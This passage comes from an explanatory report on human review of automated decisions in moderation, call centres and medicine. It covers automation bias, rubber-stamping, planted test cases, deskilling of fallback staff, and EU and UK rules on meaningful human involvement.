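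A machine's influence can also improve people's judgment. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged real disputes between customers and merchants. Those who worked alone showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI reduced most of these but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had written high-quality suggestions based on the views of real moderators, so the experiment doesn't show what bad suggestions would do.

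### Experts on familiar work

Studies may disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differed. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that resembled their own work. Some studies of such specialists did find bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers, who often had to judge unfamiliar matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

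This comparison is encouraging for moderators and experienced call-centre staff, but it isn't an experiment. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and some of their tasks were harder, so expertise may explain only part of the difference. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that expertise did not protect people from the bias that a decision aid's design can produce.

Doctors can also follow bad advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

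| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate on the misleading cases as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of them wrong. It is hard to say how often radiologists would make these errors in a hospital, because the AI was simulated and far less reliable than one a hospital would buy.

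The difference from the Snapchat result may come from the material being reviewed. A moderator can read a short post in seconds and compare it with a rule, while a mammogram leaves more room for doubt. If so, moderators would be most likely to accept a wrong label on ambiguous posts, which are the ones a confidence band sends to them.

### How the handoff boundary encourages approval

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and others have documented it in visual searches such as airport baggage screening. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of the cancerous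 cells. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

A better machine makes the reviewer's job harder because its errors are rarer. Suppose the machine in the earlier example improves until only 10 of its 1,000 decisions are wrong. If Ben keeps the same skill and the same standard for objecting, he will catch six errors and overturn 30 correct decisions. Final accuracy is then 96.6%, worse than the 99.0% the machine would have achieved alone.

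Ben can do better by objecting less often. In the standard signal detection model, a reviewer gets the highest accuracy by setting

c = ln[(1 − e) ÷ e] ÷ d′,

where e is the machine's error rate and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Machine errors per 1,000 | Ben's standard | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | original | 30 | 29 | 95.1% |
| 50 | best for accuracy | 19 | 7 | 96.2% |
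| 10 | original | 6 | 30 | 96.6% |
| 10 | best for accuracy | about 1 | about 1 | 99.1% |

With the better machine, a skilled reviewer who aims for the highest accuracy should approve almost everything, including about nine in ten of its errors. From outside, this would look like rubber-stamping. If a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision, Ben's original standard is better than no review, not counting his time. Missed threats of violence may well do that much harm. A manager who wants Ben to keep objecting at that rate has to tell him so, and must not mark him down for the 30 decisions he wrongly overturns.

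The confidence band helps here. In the first example of 100 posts, 20 went to a moderator and half of those broke the rules, so the moderator constantly saw both kinds. Requiring human approval for every automated decision has the opposite effect. If 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals are wrong, as its reported precision implies, a moderator who spent 18 seconds checking each one would come across a wrong one about every 12 or 13 minutes.

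Quotas can add to the pressure to approve. Suppose a moderator has to finish 200 cases an hour. Approving the machine's decision takes 15 seconds, and overturning it takes 60, because the moderator must choose a rule and write a note. Approving all 200 takes 50 minutes, but overturning 20 of them and approving the rest takes 65. To meet the quota, the moderator can overturn at most 13 decisions an hour, even if more are wrong.

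Reviewers can also have reasons other than saving time to agree with the AI. If a supervisor questions every override but no approvals, a cautious employee will approve doubtful cases. Pay can also discourage reviewers from stepping in, as when Alibaba's workers earned no quality bonus for chats they took over from the AI.

The problem is extreme for users of AI agents, because an agent may ask for permission before many of its actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even an attentive user could not make an informed choice.

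Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The paper cautions developers against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may reflect habit or fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that weak oversight can reinforce itself through training. If a developer trains a model on approvals given without thought, the training treats the model's mistakes as correct.

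### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct way to prevent rubber-stamping and automation bias is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this and similar techniques reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. However, three such techniques failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged how likely psychiatric patients were to become violent. They failed especially among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

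Researchers also disagree about how to interpret some results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment whose authors had concluded that predicting a risk before or after seeing the AI's answer made little difference. In the new analysis, people who predicted first relied on the AI more appropriately. Overall, the evidence favours judging first, but the size of the benefit seems to depend on the task and the person.

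The time lost by having reviewers judge before they see the machine's answer depends on how much time that answer saves. In the Snapchat study, naming the rule saved no time, and marking the offending words saved only 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%. A platform would therefore lose little time by hiding its classifier's verdict until the moderator had decided. For long documents or computer code, where checking a draft is usually much quicker than producing one, judging first could remove most of the time savings from automation.

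Once reviewers have recorded a judgment, the platform may not need to show them the machine's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgments instead of giving people advice. Software could close cases where the two agree and send the rest to a second person. A lazy moderator could still guess but couldn't copy the machine, and frequent disagreements would reveal the guessing. Moderators would also keep practising the whole task, which may help them keep their skills.

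### Planting errors in the queue

Planted cases can measure how people review, but they can also change it. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One image in three had a known answer, and users learned at once whether they had got it right. The researchers set the share of cancerous cells among these known images at 20% for some users and 50% for others. Among the remaining images, the share was 20% for everyone.

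Users who saw the balanced set missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images, but they raised more false alarms. Planting more errors seems to make people more willing to object, which is useful when missed errors do more harm than false alarms. The experiment did not involve reviewing a machine's decisions, so the result may plausibly apply to moderators, but this has not been tested.

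Planting 50 errors among 1,000 ordinary decisions from Ben's improved machine would raise the share of errors from 1% to almost 6%. It would add 5% to his workload, or 15 minutes at 18 seconds per decision. The organisation would also have to write realistic errors, keep them up to date and make sure no planted decision reached a real customer. It should tell staff that the tests exist, since people who discover them by accident may take them for a trap.

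The tests probably need to be frequent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades quickly. Participants also fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the experiment, after seeing their results from the first half, when they had fixed 28%. Practice may explain some of that gain.

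### Second reviewers and required reasons

Blind second review, which can remove false alarms from an audit, can also catch errors that the first reviewer missed. Suppose Ben, working with the original machine, has an equally skilled colleague who makes mistakes independently of him. Together they would catch 42 of the 50 errors, compared with 30 for Ben alone. At least one of them would also object to 57 correct decisions, and a third person would have to settle the about 80 cases on which they disagreed. The organisation would pay for 1,000 more reviews and those 80 decisions to catch at most 12 more errors.

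Real reviewers work under the same conditions, so their errors are not independent. In the experiment where one cell in ten was cancerous, a majority vote of seven students missed more of the cancerous cells than a single student did. Each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, so adding votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no preserves more of what people know. On DiagnosUs, the majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells when the known images were 20% cancerous. Epping and colleagues also asked users for probabilities and corrected these using each user's results on the known images. After a further correction for the group as a whole, the average of nine corrected answers missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms. Nine opinions per case would be too expensive for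 routine moderation, but an organisation could afford them for a small audit sample.

Requiring reasons can backfire if only reviewers who disagree with the machine have to give them. Beck and colleagues found that workers objected less when objecting took more typing. The researchers suggest having one group judge whether the machine is right and another correct the decisions that the first group rejects. An organisation could also ask for a short reason with approvals, so that both choices take about the same effort. That slows down every case, and reviewers may soon paste in the same sentence each time.

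A more demanding version asks people to consider why the machine might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced overreliance more than standard explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Frustrated moderators with quotas to meet will look for ways around them.

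AI can give reviewers arguments on both sides of a decision. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts with different kinds of AI help. One group saw a single suggested legal category with a reason, while another saw arguments for and against several categories. People who saw both sides chose the right category more often when the AI was wrong, but those who saw the single suggestion decided faster when it was right. The participants were ordinary users who each handled two illegal posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether moderators would still read the arguments after a thousand posts.

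*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Highlighting the offending words in a post meets that condition, but a page of fluent reasoning about a refund dispute may not.

### Giving each reviewer fewer cases

There is little direct evidence that giving rushed reviewers more time per case improves their reviews. In Beck and colleagues' statistical model, workers who spent longer on the task were more accurate and let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. The simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The researchers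 did not randomly assign extra time in either experiment.

If moderators take 36 seconds per post instead of 18, the platform needs twice as many of them to handle the same queue. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many changes from the same agent. Rotation doesn't require more staff, but they did not test whether it works.

An organisation can also give reviewers more time for each case by sending them fewer cases. Some coding tools already do this for permission prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Anthropic introduced an automatic mode in its coding agent, Claude Code, partly to reduce approval fatigue. A platform with 1,000 decisions and enough staff time to examine 200 properly would do better to review only 200 and let the machine's decision stand on the rest. Those 200 would be the cases where a person is most likely to improve the outcome,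 plus some planted cases and a random audit sample. If the platform asked for quick approval of all 1,000 instead, it would pay for 1,000 reviews without knowing how many of the cases reviewers had actually examined.

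## Whether the people held in reserve keep their skills

Moderators who review only the cases where a person is most likely to help no longer see most ordinary cases. If they learn to judge difficult cases by handling ordinary ones, even a well-chosen handoff boundary could slowly erode the skills it relies on.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic version of this argument about industrial plants and aircraft, where a human operator takes over when the automatic controls fail. It has three premises:

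1. Unusual situations require skill. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
2. Skill requires practice. People forget what they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results.
3. Automation removes the practice, because the machine now does the everyday work.

Operators therefore gradually lose the skills they are kept on to provide. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

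### How well the argument fits service work

Some unusual cases require little skill. Most restaurant employees could take an order that confused a voice system. Some failures can also wait. Bainbridge noted that if shutting a process down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically, and a shop can promise to call a customer back the next day. The argument is strongest when a mistake is serious, the case can't wait and an untrained person would probably get it wrong, as with a fraud in progress or a threat written in unfamiliar slang.

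The link between skill and practice is better established. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade faster in tasks that depend on thinking or accuracy than in physical ones. Call-centre work and moderation depend almost entirely on thinking.

The claim that automation removes practice fits service work less well. Bainbridge's operator watched a process that ran itself, whereas a call-centre agent still answers calls all day. The AI handles only the ordinary calls, so the agent's skill is at risk only if agents learn something from those calls that they need for difficult ones. Drive-thru employees are closer to Bainbridge's operator. In the earlier example of a restaurant with 300 orders a day and a 3% intervention rate, the whole crew shares nine interventions a day.

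Routine cases probably teach some of what hard cases need. The Taobao worker who traced a customer's missing money to a service fee had to know which deductions are normal, and handling ordinary refunds is a good way to learn that. A moderator who has read hundreds of friendly posts in a dialect knows how its speakers tease each other, which would be hard to learn from a queue of borderline posts.

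But the benefit of routine cases must shrink with repetition, because an agent who has reset 2,000 passwords will learn nothing about billing disputes from resetting another. Routine cases therefore probably help newcomers most, and the variety of cases probably matters more than the number. A company could test this by giving a random half of its new agents some simple calls along with the difficult ones and comparing how both groups handle difficult calls three months later.

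### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI ran only on some days, and the researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

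Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took.

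The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. Either the doctors' own detection had declined by more than the AI made up for, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

Chance may also have played a part. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which often happens when unusually good results return to normal. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and the men's fall was small enough to be random.

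Even if the decline was real, lack of practice probably did not cause it. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the later period, only about a fifth fewer than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who had come to rely on the AI were less focused and motivated without it. Such a change in habits could appear within weeks, but it differs from the loss of skill Bainbridge described, and extra practice might not reverse it.

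In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on an AI to spot growths may turn their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

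A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
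|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed clearly between the first and last periods, once the analysis of the inexperienced doctors accounted for differences between patients. The result doesn't rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. Some inexperienced doctors also performed very few examinations in the last period, and they had gained many months of general experience by then.

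The Polish doctors in these trials were also still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, a temporary change in habits would therefore show up only in the Polish trial. An employee who takes over during an outage is more like the Polish doctors, because the AI was working the day before. The Norwegian result is reassuring about permanent damage but is weaker evidence about the first hours of an outage.

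### Pilots and recent practice

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to Inside Science, the researchers had pilots fly without the autopilot, without the system that tells them where to steer, and finally with all the automation off.

Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work". The researchers suggested that keeping such skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation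 is in control.

If service work follows the same pattern, a restaurant employee will remember how to enter an order at the till but may struggle to keep track of a family's five changes to it. The comparison is loose, because a pilot trains for years and a drive-thru employee may train for days.

Other studies suggest that manual skill also needs regular practice. Gan and Gan describe one in which Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This is a correlation, and better pilots may choose to fly by hand more often. Still, it gives managers reason to doubt that a long-serving employee will always be able to step back in.

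### Skills that newcomers never learn

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Operators at the time relied on experience they had gained by running their plants by hand before automation, but their successors would never have that experience. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who use an AI agent for an unfamiliar task may never develop the knowledge they need to oversee it.

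Where staff turn over quickly, this matters more than forgetting. Suppose a call centre replaces 40% of its staff each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave. Three years after it introduces an AI, only about 22% of the staff will have done the job without one. Even if they forget nothing, most of the reserve will have learned the job after the AI took over the simple calls. The Alibaba workers had about a year's experience on average, which shows how quickly this could happen.

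A small experiment offers weak evidence that easy access to AI slows learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could pay for AI help. Scores without help rose by 1.95 points in the group with no AI, 1.66 in the group offered expensive AI and 1.32 in the group offered cheap AI. If cheap AI had no effect, a gap this large between the no-AI and cheap-AI groups would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

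Customer-support agents who received AI suggestions seem to have learned from them. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a system that suggested replies based on successful past conversations. Productivity rose by 14% on average and by up to 35% among the least experienced or least productive agents. During occasional outages, agents who had used the system for several months handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. These gains were concentrated among agents who had followed its suggestions closely.

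This result counts against a general claim that AI deskills support staff, but it has limits. Outages were rare and may have affected unusual chats, and the comparison measured speed rather than the quality of the solution. More importantly, the agents still ran every conversation themselves and could learn from the AI's help as they worked. When an AI completes the simple chats alone, agents never see how it handles them.

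It is reasonable to worry that call-centre staff, moderators and drive-thru employees become less skilled at working unaided after an AI takes over some of their cases, but no published study appears to have measured this. The Alibaba trial followed workers for only 17 days and did not test for it. Evidence from other fields is also thin. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only the Polish study as direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds the example of aviation and "a set of small or correlational findings".

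### How a better machine can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan built a five-part mathematical model of how much human skill an organisation would choose to maintain. In the model, people look for a certain kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working.

**Detection.** Reviewers combine the evidence that anyone could see, their own trained skill and the checker's evidence. The model uses d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, and adds the three sources together:

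d′² = 0.25 + K + G,

where K is the reviewers' skill and G is the checker's contribution. G is 2.25 for the weakest checker in the example, 6.25 for the middle one and 16 for the strongest, and it falls to zero during an outage. Reviewers may raise false alarms on 5% of sound work. The share of errors they detect is then Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

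**Fading.** Reviewers lose 15% of their skill in each period. Practice and training add to what is left:

next period's K = 0.85 × K + new skill.

Practice costs money because people do work by hand that the machine could do faster. Training also costs money, although the first small amount is cheaper than practice.

If the checker is working, there is a 3% chance that it will be out in the next period. If it is out, there is an 88% chance that it will still be out in the next period. Over the long run, it is out 20% of the time.

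The organisation picks the amounts of practice and training that minimise their cost plus the harm from missed errors, now and in the future. It anticipates the loss of skill and pays for all the harm, so the result does not depend on carelessness.

The table shows what happens after the checker has worked for a long time and then fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected 10 periods later |
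|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of the model, in which a "period" has no fixed length. Gan and Gan chose the model's parameters for illustration and did not estimate them from any real organisation.

The result follows from the formula for detection. Suppose the organisation raises K from 2 to 3. With the weakest checker working, reviewers catch 7.5 more errors in every 100. With the strongest, they catch about 0.1 more, because there are hardly any left to catch. During an outage, reviewers catch 12 more in every 100 whichever checker the organisation uses, but outages are less common than normal operation. An organisation with an excellent checker therefore gains little from skilled reviewers most of the time, so it cuts back on practice.

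The crucial assumption is that human skill is useful while the checker is working, but less so as the checker improves. If skill mattered only during outages, a better checker would not by itself make it less valuable. Some tools instead make experts more useful, for example by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret. An organisation with a better tool of this kind might invest more in its people.

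This assumption fits review better than fallback. A moderator who checks a classifier's removals contributes to the same decisions as the classifier, but a call-centre agent contributes nothing to the calls that an AI completes alone. A more accurate AI would therefore not weaken the agent's skill in the way the model describes. It could still weaken that skill by taking more of the calls agents learn from, or by failing so rarely that managers stop preparing for failures.

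In the model, the strongest checker is still the best choice on average. Over a long period that includes outages, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During outages alone, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% and the one with the weakest misses 23.0%. Whether the higher rate during outages is acceptable depends on whether the organisation cares about its average or needs to meet a minimum standard at all times. A rule that reviewers must always be able to detect at least half the errors would add about 15% to costs with the strongest checker and nothing with the others.

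Organisations that don't bear all the harm from errors keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. This is relevant to customer service, where customers bear much of the cost of mistakes.

Retraining people after a failure doesn't solve the problem either, because it takes time. In a separate calculation, Gan and Gan suppose that staff lose 10% of their skill per period and that new training takes four periods to help. To stay at the required level until then, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs.

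### Hard cases, training and skills that can go

Automation can also give people more practice at difficult work. In the earlier call-centre example, staff spent two thirds of their time on difficult calls before automation and all of it afterwards. An agent who works the same hours so handles 1.5 times as many difficult calls, which could build considerable expertise. But Bainbridge's point about feedback applies too. An agent who never finds out whether a solution worked will learn much less from each call.

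The benefit may also depend on how skilled the agent already is. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with 40 sales agents in which an AI filtered out uninterested customers. Less skilled agents took longer over the harder cases that remained and reported stress and lower morale, while more skilled agents reported more motivation and satisfaction. The experiment did not measure what either group learned, but it suggests that giving beginners only hard cases is a poor way to train them.

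Training can replace some of the lost practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 analysis of medical studies in which practice on simulators taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training. Bainbridge argued that trainers should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge also thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence, which is a fair criticism of call centres that drill their staff in scripts. Service firms have an advantage over nuclear plants because they have plenty of real difficult cases to train on. A call centre can replay last month's disputes to trainees, stop before the agent's decision and compare the trainees' answers with what eventually happened.

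Some skills aren't worth keeping. Moderators don't need to compare digital fingerprints by hand, for example. A company can decide which skills to keep by working out what it would do if the AI were unavailable for a day. If the work could wait, or a second AI from another supplier could do it, the company needs few people in reserve. It could also accept more false alarms during an outage. In Gan and Gan's model, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% of sound work increases detection with the strongest checker from 21.5% to 50.6% at the start of the outage. For a platform, that would mean delaying many harmless posts for a few hours.

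### Minimum practice for people in reserve

Aviation and nuclear power don't leave the amount of practice to each employer. Gan and Gan summarise the US rules.

| Job | Minimum recent practice | If the person falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilot | three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within 90 days | may not serve as a pilot on it |
| Reactor operator | seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter | 40 hours of supervised work before returning |

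Reactor operators must also pass a test every year and practise certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. Ordinary shifts seldom include an emergency, so hours on shift alone would not prepare them for one. Similarly, a pilot could satisfy the pilots' rule and still never navigate without a map display, one of the skills that weakened in Casner and colleagues' study.

Encouraging people to practice their skills may achieve little if no one measures whether they do. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to include more manual flying. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

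A minimum number of hours would be useless in most call centres, because agents already spend the whole week on calls. A company would need to require a certain mix of cases instead. In the example with 60 simple and 40 difficult calls, sending a random tenth of the simple calls to people would add 24 minutes to 480 minutes of work, or 5%. The company could give most of these calls to newcomers and use them to compare how people and the AI handle the same kinds of request.

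A restaurant could turn off its voice AI for an hour a day. At 300 orders over 12 hours, that would give employees about 25 complete orders, compared with nine interventions over the whole day. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Taco Bell's reported move towards using people at busy times and AI at quiet ones would also keep employees in practice, but beginners would have to learn during the rush, and a quiet hour without AI would suit them better.

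An audit sample can also give moderators practice if the platform hides the classifier's decision from them. They would see ordinary posts as well as borderline ones and make the whole judgment themselves. The sample should be no larger than the audit or the practice requires, because some of the removed posts are distressing.

Rotating between supervising an AI and handling full cases would also help specialists keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation mainly to protect people's attention, and they propose separate measures to preserve skills. Some rotations help only with attention. For example, moving a tired moderator from one review queue to another may restore attention, but it provides no practice at judging posts without the AI.

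Any minimum is a guess until the company tests whether it works. Gan and Gan recommend regular tests without the AI, using planted errors where real ones are too rare. At 18 seconds per case, a moderator would need about an hour for a test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases. This could reveal a serious weakness in one person, but a gradual decline would show only in the average of a large team.

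These measures all make an organisation look less automated. The call centre that returns a tenth of its simple calls to people lowers its automation rate from 60% to 54%. A manager whose bonus depends on that rate will be tempted to cancel the practice calls as soon as the lines get busy, so the company should leave them out of the calculation.

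## What the law counts as human involvement

Regulators set a minimum amount of practice for pilots and reactor operators, but call centres and platforms mostly decide how skilled their fallback staff should be. The main legal question for these organisations is whether a person took a real part in a decision, and it arises mostly when the decision seriously affects someone.

### Serious decisions under the GDPR

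Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some decisions that machines make about people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest "solely" on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example.

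Drive-thru orders and most customer enquiries don't meet the third condition. An AI that cancelled a customer's contract would meet it, because cancellation changes the customer's legal position. Whether a content moderation decision meets it depends on how much the decision affects the user. Banning an account that somebody earns a living from probably meets it, while taking down a holiday video probably doesn't.

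A company may still leave such a decision to the machine if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Article 22 does not cover a decision if a reviewer takes a real part before it is made, but the article still covers a decision that someone only reconsiders afterwards as a safeguard.

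The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says reviewers need the power to overrule the algorithm without fear of punishment. They also need a general understanding of how the algorithm works and access to relevant facts that it lacks. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist appointment. The Dutch authority issued its guidelines later that year, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

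In August 2026, the same authority announced that it had fined Uber almost €825 million under these rules. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cost the drivers income. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed and, according to a report carried by Euronext, denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

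The authority found no human involvement in this case, so the case does not show how much would have been enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

For drivers and couriers, a newer law is stricter. Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It doesn't protect a shopkeeper or video maker who loses an account, although the loss of income may be just as serious.

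### When a score is the decision

A company might avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce a score and a person act on it. A 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU), *OQ v Land Hessen*, limits this. In that case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information from the German credit agency SCHUFA.

The court held that the agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract, as quoted by Michalsons. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* gives two reasons. The bank refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor. Without the ruling, the agency would also not have had to explain the score to applicants, and the bank could not have explained it.

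A marketplace might buy fraud scores from a supplier and close nearly every seller account that scores above 0.9, after an employee glances at the file. Under the reasoning of the credit-score ruling, the supplier's score may be an automated decision even though an employee closes the account. A court would still have to extend that ruling to fraud scores.

The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove reliance or rubber-stamping. To show that its employees judge independently, the marketplace could have them record a decision before they see the score.

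*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), suggests as a cautious rule of thumb that organisations should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. The EDPS presents this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

### The UK's test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK on February 5, 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A company may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply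 to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

The safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which is draft guidance, gives five criteria for the person involved. That person should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
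- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors

The person should apply these criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A later challenge does not turn an automated decision into a human one either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and nobody looks at a case unless the customer objects, so the decisions lack meaningful human involvement.

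This affects any company that uses a confidence band for serious decisions. If a platform automatically closes accounts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.2 and 0.9 to a moderator, every closure above 0.9 is solely automated, however good the moderator is and even if the platform audits a sample of those closures.

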